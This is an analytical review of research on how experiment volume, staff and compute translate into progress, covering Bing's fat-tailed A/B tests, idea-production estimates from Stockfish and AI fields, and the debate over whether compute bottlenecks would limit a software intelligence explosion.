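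A company with a fixed number of users must choose between a few precise tests and many noisy ones. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the better choice depends on how often ideas are exceptionally good or bad. It analyzes tests of Bing's search ranking and interface. A 2018 version of the paper, *A/B Testing*, gives detailed figures for 1,466 tests, which averaged about 19 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

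Most changes had almost no effect. The average measured effect was 0.001%, and the middle half of the results lay within a range only 0.036 percentage points wide. The best result was a gain of 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations from the average, which a normal distribution would practically never produce. These rare successes matter to the company because practitioners value a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

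Measured effects include noise, so Azevedo and colleagues estimated the distribution of true effects. They used a Student's t-distribution, whose tails behave like those of a Pareto distribution, and estimated its α at 1.15. That tail is much thicker than in the earlier examples, where α was 3. Doubling the number of draws would improve the best result by about 83% instead of 26%.

A rough calculation in the paper explains why an α of 3 is the dividing line. Let n be the number of users in a test. The typical error is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the company adopts a change only when its measured gain is at least five times the typical error. It will then catch nearly all ideas whose true gain is at least seven times that error. Adding up the value of those ideas under a Pareto tail gives an expected gain per test of

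V(n) ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

With N users in total, the company can run N/n tests of n users each, and its combined gain is proportional to N·n^((α−3)/2). Smaller tests increase this gain if α is below 3, because the exponent on n is then negative, and reduce it if α is above 3.

At an α of 1.15, running twice as many tests with half as many users each raises the total gain by about 90%, because most of the value comes from ideas with effects large enough for small tests to detect. At an α of 5, the same change halves the total gain. Most gains are then modest, and a small test is too noisy to change the decision on whether to adopt an idea, so the company does better by testing fewer ideas more precisely. These figures apply only to small tests. Once tests are very large, extra users add little at either α.

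The full estimates for Bing support the same conclusion. A test with 1 million users would capture about 75% of the value of one with 20 million. If Bing tested 20% more ideas with the same total number of users, each test would be less precise, but Bing's gains would still rise by 18.49%, almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested (an elasticity of about 0.93).

This is an estimate of what Bing would gain, since Azevedo and colleagues did not observe the company before and after such an increase. It assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the ones Bing already tests. They found some support for this in parts of Bing where an earlier review rejects about 20% of ideas, because the review seemed to predict test results poorly. They lacked data on all the rejected ideas, though, and a company that went far beyond that 20% might run short of equally good ones.

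The model also assumes that the gains from different changes add up and that tests cost nothing to run. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024), a paper on choosing which tested changes to adopt, points out that Azevedo and colleagues leave out the cost of implementing a change and the problem of false discoveries. The Azevedo method does correct for exaggerated results by shrinking noisy estimates, and it requires a larger measured gain from a smaller test. A company that has to maintain every change it adopts may still want stronger evidence.

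The choice of measure matters even more. For two measures of whether people kept using Bing over the long run, the estimated α was about 4, which favours fewer and larger tests. Engineers considered these measures more important but usually relied on short-run ones, because long-run effects were hard to detect. The case for many small tests therefore rests on short-run measures, which are only a guide to what the company wants.

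Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their estimates to other settings, including newer products. A few faulty tests can also make a tail look fatter than it is, so they removed every test with signs of technical problems before fitting the distribution. An AI laboratory estimating its own α would need records that are similarly free of faulty experiments but still include the ideas that failed.

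### Growing backlogs of untested ideas

Unlike Bing, which had plenty of users to test its ideas on, many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on how people use AI with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

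Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

A backlog limits the value of new ideas. Suppose a team thinks of 30 hypotheses a month and can test 20, so its backlog grows by 10 a month. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 60, the team still tests 20. It benefits only if it can pick a better 20 from the longer list, which depends on how accurately it can judge an idea before testing it. More testing capacity would let it work through ideas it already has.

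The survey recorded what scientists believe about their work and didn't measure whether they made more discoveries. Its participants came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog could consist of promising hypotheses or of weak ones that AI has made easy to produce.

### What carries over to AI research

Laboratory biology is slow partly because cells and animals take time to respond. AI experiments run on computers, and software agents can start and monitor them, so a small training run can finish in hours. Bing's tests ran for at least a week, and drug trials often take years. Faster feedback lets AI researchers go through many rounds of using one result to design the next experiment. Neither Scannell and Bosley's model nor Azevedo and colleagues' model includes this advantage.

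AI improvements, such as the 20 that Karpathy's agent found, also tend to accumulate as Bing's do. A new drug, by contrast, often competes with the existing treatment for the same disease. Some AI improvements also compete, such as different learning-rate schedules. When gains depend on each other, their combined effect may also be smaller than their sum, and the 18.49% estimate for Bing assumes that this doesn't happen.

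An AI laboratory can adopt a more efficient training method without human trials or approval from a drug regulator. The nearest equivalent to a clinical trial is a full-scale training run, which is expensive but puts no patients at risk. A laboratory can also estimate how well its small experiments predict results at larger scale by training a set of designs at two sizes and comparing the rankings. Drug developers can rarely compare enough candidates this way to learn much.

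The problem of predictive validity applies fully to AI research. Halving the number of users in a Bing test makes the result noisier, but the test still measures the same change on the same kind of user. When an AI laboratory halves the size of a training run, the design that performs best may differ from the best one at the larger size. Repeating the small run many times would remove the noise but not this difference. Scannell and Bosley make the same distinction between reliability and validity; larger samples improve only reliability.

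An AI laboratory that runs more experiments by making each one smaller could see returns like those in online product testing or like those in drug screening. If small runs rank designs much as large runs do, and a few ideas account for most of the gains, the estimates for Bing suggest that gains would grow almost in proportion to the number of experiments. If the ranking changes with scale, the laboratory could run ten times as many experiments without getting better at choosing designs.

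## Historical estimates of how research effort turns into better algorithms

Economists can also estimate returns without knowing how well any single test predicts the outcome. They compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew, usually over decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for the American economy and for particular industries, products and firms. They split growth into two factors:

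growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is growth per researcher. For the whole economy, the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker.

### Falling research productivity and steady progress

The density of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly once a decade.

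The usual measure of progress for a whole economy is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In Bloom and colleagues' data, it grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. At that rate, effort doubles about every 13 years, so if total factor productivity keeps growing at a steady rate, research productivity halves in the same time. Progress can continue at the same pace as long as the number of researchers doubles whenever each one's contribution halves.

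Falling research productivity is a poor guide to what extra effort would achieve. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was about 5. For the American economy, dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives an r of only 0.27, which means that doubling research would eventually raise the economy's productivity by about a fifth. Yet research productivity fell at a similar pace in both cases, because it is the growth rate divided by research effort and so falls whenever effort grows and the growth rate doesn't. A laboratory that triples its experiments and finds fewer improvements per experiment may still be getting a large return.

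### Tests and progress in computer chess

The historical estimate most relevant to experiment volume comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its contributors propose small changes to the code and test them on a shared platform called Fishtest. *Estimating Idea Production* measures effort by the number of tests completed per day. It measures efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. A gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, counts as a doubling of efficiency.

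With 255 observations of efficiency, Erdil and colleagues could estimate both exponents. They put λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β at 0.48 (0.07) and r at 0.83 (0.15). These estimates imply that doubling the number of tests would immediately speed up progress by about 31% (95% range roughly 18% to 46%), and that a permanent doubling would eventually make the program about 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

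Dividing the growth rates is simpler but gives a very different answer. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, which would make r about 2.4. This method is reliable only when progress has settled into a steady relation with the growth of effort. A project with many easy improvements left can advance quickly even with a constant number of tests, and dividing the growth rates wrongly attributes that progress to the growth in testing. If the number of tests had stayed flat, the estimated return would have been infinite. In the fitted model, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run.

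Fishtest measures playing strength directly, so weak predictive validity, a problem in drug screening, probably doesn't explain the low λ. Overlap between tests is a more likely reason. But the evidence that tests affect progress at all is modest. Erdil and colleagues fitted models with and without an effect of tests to the first 80% of the data, and the remaining 20% was about 16 times as probable under the model with the effect. Contributors may also run more tests when they see promising ideas. The estimate doesn't correct for this, so part of the apparent effect of testing could come from the ideas that prompted it.

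### Other software and language models

Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. They then used Bayesian inference, starting from very broad assumptions about λ and β and narrowing them with that single average rate.

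| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r, median (90% interval) | λ, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 0.29–6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 0.27–6.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 0.39–11.3 |
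| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 0.22–5.8 |

The high figure for SAT solvers is less reliable than its interval suggests, because its doubling time comes from combining a paper's general statement that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data, though it considers values of r above 1 plausible in the other fields. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort would rise with their efficiency, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1. A laboratory deciding whether to run more experiments faces no such threshold, because the eventual gain from extra effort rises smoothly with r.

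More recent work also covers language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examine computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values well below 1.

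Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method to estimate an r of about 1 for frontier AI laboratories. They assume that efficiency, staff and research compute are all tripling each year, and divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff and compute. They leave out growth in the computation that runs AI research agents because laboratories don't publish how much they spend on it.

The value of r depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is used in the division. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, and the table shows the r that each would imply if effort triples every year.

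| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Initial training of frontier-sized models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Initial training, average over many models | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

Using the highest efficiency estimate instead of the lowest raises r more than fivefold, even when the measure of effort stays the same. Uncertainty about efficiency alone therefore produces a range for r about as wide as the published intervals.

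### Why parallel trends reveal r but hardly λ

If a laboratory's effort and efficiency have both tripled every year for a decade, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1, so λ and β must be equal. They could both be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and each pair would fit this history perfectly. When both are low, extra effort adds little immediately, but the difficulty of finding improvements also rises more slowly, and the two effects cancel out along the trend.

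The pairs give different forecasts once the laboratory departs from its trend. Suppose effort is proportional to experiments, and the laboratory doubles its experiments overnight, then keeps tripling its effort each year from the higher level. Without the doubling, efficiency would rise from 1 to 3 in the first year.

| λ and β | Immediate change in the rate of progress | Efficiency after one year | Lead over the old path after ten years |
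|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.25 | 1.19× | 3.6 | 1.9× |
| Both 0.5 | 1.41× | 4.1 | 2.0× |
| Both 1 | 2.00× | 5.0 | 2.0× |

After ten years, the three laboratories are almost equally far ahead of where they would have been without doubling their experiments. In the first year, however, the extra gain from doubling ranges from 0.6 to 2. We can use a historical estimate of r to predict roughly the long-run effect of a permanent increase in experiments, but it is little help in predicting how much faster methods will improve this year.

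Real data come close to this extreme case. In Bloom and colleagues' series for the American economy, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three for separating λ from β. From these data, they estimate λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. The data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on growth.

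Economists often choose λ by assumption. Bloom and colleagues assume that it is 1 and find a β of 3.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.75 and revises β down to 2.4. The ratio λ/β hardly changes (0.32 and 0.31), but doubling research effort would immediately double the growth rate if λ is 1 and raise it by 68% if λ is 0.75.

The four software fields show the same pattern. Before seeing any data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90% interval whose upper end was about 1,400 times its lower end. For computer vision, one observation reduced that ratio to about 3, while the ratio for λ fell only from about 160 to about 21. Doubling effort would speed up progress by 22% at the low end of the updated λ interval and by a factor of 65 at the high end.

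Some forecasts nevertheless depend on λ by itself. Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. Using Ho and Whitfill's average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, they find that the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months. A λ of 0.5 with the same r would fit a history of steady growth equally well but would give about 44 months. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to reconcile with any overlap between researchers' work, since it means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6.

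Researchers can separate the two exponents only when effort departs from its trend. The number of Stockfish tests rose and fell enough for this, which is why the Stockfish estimates have small standard errors. Ho and Whitfill propose creating such variation by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. AI companies now report a sudden rise in experiment counts, which could also help if they published comparable measures of efficiency from before and after the rise.

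### Mismeasured effort, borrowed ideas and growing compute

Estimates of r depend on how research effort is measured. Except for the chess estimate and the one by Cunningham and colleagues, these figures for software count only people. If each person also runs more experiments than before, the return to experiments is lower than the return to people. In the computer vision data, the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year, which makes r about 1.45 by simple division. If each author had also run 50% more experiments each year, the number of experiments would have grown 2.8-fold a year, and r measured against experiments would be about 0.9.

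A count of authors also depends on how broadly researchers define the field. A new subject starts with very few people, so a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one and gives a lower r. Both counts miss ideas from outside the field. Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, a technique that draws heavily on research outside chess. Dividing Stockfish's gains by the number of its own tests therefore credits those tests with some gains that came from outside work. Bloom and colleagues left the falling price of light out of their study for a similar reason: they could not assemble a series covering all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs.

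Growing compute is probably the most serious problem for estimates of r in AI. Laboratories had far more compute each year for both experiments and training. Chan and colleagues warn that an estimate based on people alone may credit researchers with gains that required the extra compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of its measured benefit appeared only because training runs grew. With a fixed stock of computers, r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

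Ho and Whitfill's figures for AI laboratories give an idea of the size of this effect. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Comparing efficiency with staff alone gives an r of about 1.3. If compute makes up two thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one third, r falls to just under 1. Adding only staff would then bring a third of that return, or about 0.3, while adding only compute would bring about 0.6. Permanently doubling research compute would therefore eventually raise efficiency by a little over half. These weights assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the existing evidence on σ as inconclusive.

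Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates count only savings in a model's initial training and leave out later training and better tools for using the model, where progress has also been fast. The equation may also not hold at the current pace of progress because, as Chan and colleagues note, economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year.

### New and abandoned ideas in computer science papers

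All the estimates so far treat the growing difficulty of research as a property of the subject, regardless of who does the work. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examine 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025 and argue that this growing difficulty also depends on how widely researchers spread their attention.

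Their method treats every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and ten the next. It is new when it first becomes stable and dead after three consecutive years without being stable, though it can come back. The number of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever been stable minus those currently dead.

The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017, but declined after each jump. The number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling after each breakthrough and later dropped below the growth curve that Lu and colleagues had fitted to it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has already begun to bend downwards, although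 Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a firm conclusion.

They attribute the pattern to researchers concentrating on successful methods and moving away from the alternatives from which the next breakthrough would have to come. To measure this concentration, they took the ten most distinctive keywords of each paper and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025.

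If this explanation is right, adding researchers or experiments can reduce the variety of what a field tries. Weitzman's model of recombined ideas can't produce that result, because its stock of ideas only grows. The returns to a laboratory's extra experiments would then depend on whether they explore neglected designs or refine the one everybody already uses.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. New ideas declined after AlexNet even though attention didn't become more concentrated, so something else must have caused at least that decline. The second, larger drop coincided with greater concentration, but two cycles are too few to establish that one caused the other. Lu and colleagues found similar rises and declines in structural biology after a new form of electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. But AlphaFold seems to have revived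 many dormant ideas while adding relatively few new ones.

The curves are also weak evidence of exhaustion. Lu and colleagues fit a six-parameter formula to each cycle separately, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly observations. A formula that flexible would fit almost any rise followed by a dip.

Counting nouns has its own problems. It misses new methods with old names, such as "attention", and counts new product names as new ideas. A noun can also disappear because researchers now take the idea for granted or call it something else. Lu and colleagues got similar results with a second noun-extraction program and with whole noun phrases, so extraction errors are unlikely to explain their findings. These checks don't show that words track ideas, however. Papers also omit methods that companies keep secret, which may include many of the most valuable recent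 ones.

Most importantly, a noun does not show how much computation an idea saves. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell steeply between 2019 and 2026, a period that includes the severe drop in active ideas. Algorithmic progress therefore remained rapid even as the vocabulary shrank, but laboratories were also multiplying their staff and compute, which could have hidden any increase in how hard improvements were to find.

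## Laboratory spending data on whether compute and researchers can replace each other

Staff and compute grew together for most of the period behind the historical estimates, so those estimates are little help in predicting what happens when one grows without the other. A laboratory can run more experiments by buying computers, without hiring many more people to design them and interpret the results. The progress from those extra experiments then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking. Economists have tried to estimate σ from what AI companies spend on each.

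### A formula for combining compute and labour

Let K be research compute and L cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems put into research. The usual formula assumes that σ stays constant however much of each input a laboratory uses:

E = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is the research effort that enters the idea production function, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If K and L are multiples of today's amounts, E starts at 1. The exponent ρ expresses σ on another scale, so ρ is −1 when σ is 0.5 and 0 when σ is 1. It is unrelated to the correlation in the drug-screening model. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas case. Doubling both inputs doubles E for any σ.

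In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through an example with equal weights on labour and compute and a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83). If labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed, the labour term falls from 1 to 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, while the compute term stays at 1. Their average is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so ten times the labour produces 2.8 times the effort. With unlimited labour, the labour term falls to zero and the average to 0.5, so effort can never exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its starting level.

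With equal weights, the same limit applies to compute. Ten times the compute with the same labour also gives 2.8 times the effort, and no amount of compute raises effort more than 32 times. Running more experiments without adding labour therefore has diminishing returns, even if no experiment duplicates another. At the start, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to effort, but this falls to 0.39% after compute has grown tenfold and 0.20% after it has grown a thousandfold.

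The table shows how much effort rises when one input grows and the other stays fixed, again with equal weights.

| σ | 3 times as much | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Within this range, σ hardly matters for a threefold increase but matters a great deal for a thousandfold one. Laboratories now make increases of about threefold in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If σ were close to zero, it would matter even for a threefold increase, because compute and labour would be useful only in nearly fixed proportions, and a laboratory that started with the right balance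 would gain little or nothing by tripling one of them.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate the weight on compute from its share of research spending, which they put at between 0.59 and 0.75. In a competitive market, that share should equal the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. A researcher on DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, said the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That implies an elasticity of 0.70, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range, though it is one person's guess.

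If compute has two thirds of the weight and ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour can raise effort at most 7.6-fold, while unlimited compute can raise it up to 243-fold. Such a laboratory has much more to gain from extra experiments than from extra staff. The spending share reflects only the current gain from compute, and σ determines how quickly that gain declines as the laboratory buys more.

### How Whitfill and Wu estimated σ

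Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded to prices. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost keeps buying compute until the last dollar spent on it adds as much as the last dollar spent on staff. Writing H for the number of employees, w for the wage and p for the price of a unit of compute, the formula then implies:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget stays the same. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per employee, and compute's share rises. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls.

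The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 yearly observations. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. The best wage data come from the financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018). Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

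Research compute was the hardest input to measure. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute for every company in every year by applying that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's published models.

The estimate of σ from these data is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, so a laboratory could keep speeding up its research by adding only one of them.

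The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the largest current models. That number is x·K/K_train, where K_train is the compute that goes into training the company's models and x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The equation gains one term:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln(K_train) + constant

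The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after accounting for data errors. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Both versions use the same companies and prices but differ in the assumed minimum size of a useful experiment. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls by 30% a year while the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples. Each year, a test of fixed size then costs 30% less, but a test that uses 1% of the largest run's compute costs 2.8 times as much.

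If tests of a fixed size remain useful, experiments have become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies have responded by shifting their budgets towards compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. If useful tests have to grow with the largest models, experiments have become more expensive, and companies have kept paying for them because researchers can't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

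| Change to the method | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

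The paper describes the results as similar in all these tests, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. This test accounts for better algorithms making experiments cheaper, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. The effective price of compute then fell much faster than the price of renting chips, so the same increase in purchases implies a weaker response to price. With a σ of 0.89 and equal weights, adding only one input could raise effort at most about 325-fold. That limit is still distant, but the finding that compute and labour are strong substitutes depends on leaving algorithmic progress out of the price.

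The near-frontier estimate has a different weakness. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation and cancels out. This leaves the estimate of σ to depend entirely on whether headcount moved with relative prices. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but mostly because the ratio is assumed to be fixed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time, since they are in effect assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments per company stayed constant.

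They don't settle on either version. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the first version were correct. They also note that companies may buy more compute for reasons unrelated to its price, and that the formula treats all researchers as interchangeable.

Readers of an early draft also pointed out that companies can't always hire quickly and that they get discounts on large chip orders, so they may be far from the cheapest mix that the method assumes. One reader guessed that Anthropic's spending on compute relative to staff was about nine times what the simplest model would predict. Another calculated that the draft's figures implied about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, when the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that an error of this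 kind wouldn't affect σ as long as its size was unrelated to relative prices.

### What share of compute goes to experiments

Better data on research compute have appeared since. Epoch AI based its $5 billion estimate of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute that year, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company divides the two.

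Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million. That leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments and other development work. The estimate is rough, because for GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. But even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

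Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of this spending that went to final training runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. For each dollar spent on final runs, the three companies spent about $3.40, $7.10 and $9.40, respectively, on other R&D compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed 33 cents. A constant error in this ratio would not affect their results, and their method allows for lasting differences between companies. But if the ratio also changes from year to year, their near-frontier estimate is unreliable.

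We can also use these figures to estimate how many large tests a laboratory can afford. OpenAI's $4.5 billion would have paid for about 900 tests, each costing 1% of what it spent on all its final runs. The true number was lower because much of the money went to other work. Denain and Wu add that chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on final runs.

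### The case that experiments limit progress

The dispute over σ arose from the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of computers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a shortage of compute would probably stop this early on. Even if a laboratory had unlimited brilliant researchers who designed its experiments perfectly, the number of experiments it could run would limit its progress, which would slow as improvements became harder to find.

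They support this with three kinds of evidence. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both at three- to fourfold a year. One study of American manufacturing estimates σ between labour and capital at about 0.7, which in the table limits effort to between five and six times its starting level. Researchers have also automated much of their own programming, first with specialised libraries and then with AI tools, without any dramatic acceleration in science.

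Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Two matching growth rates don't show that one caused the other. The automation argument is also limited, because it concerns how one research task can replace another rather than how thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports them more directly, reporting that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

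### The replies from Davidson and Greenblatt

Davidson's reply in Forethought's paper begins by questioning the manufacturing and economy-wide estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. The economy-wide estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87 and usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so using them to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in labour extrapolates far beyond what economists have tested. They also tend to measure effects over short periods, before companies have reorganised production around the more abundant input. Estimates over longer periods find higher values of σ.

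Clever workers also have more ways to save on the scarce input in research than in a factory, such as choosing better experiments and stopping failing runs early. In a survey Davidson cites, the median estimate from eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Economic estimates of σ leave this out because they measure the effect of more workers, rather than better ones. A laboratory also needs only one route to progress that takes little compute, such as better training data or better tools around an existing model. Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 (a σ between 0.83 and 1). Compute would then begin to limit progress seriously only after labour had grown many thousandfold.

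Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum version of Davidson's paper. The formula treats compute and labour alike, so if too little compute can hold back research, too little labour can too. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, while labour had grown by three or four. If σ were as low as in manufacturing, laboratories should by now have so much compute per researcher that adding more would be nearly useless.

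Suppose compute and labour had equal weight in the formula in 2012, compute has since grown 100-million-fold and labour a thousandfold, and ρ is −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.7). Doubling compute today would then raise research effort by only about 0.6%. Yet researchers complain of a shortage of compute, and their employers spend more on it every year. If σ were that low despite this demand, compute must have been so scarce relative to labour in 2012 that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing, which Greenblatt doubts.

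Whitfill pointed out in the same discussion that compute also became far cheaper relative to wages, so even companies with a low σ would have bought much more of it per employee. This only partly answers the objection, because with a low σ, compute's share of research budgets should also have shrunk, and Greenblatt thinks it clearly didn't.

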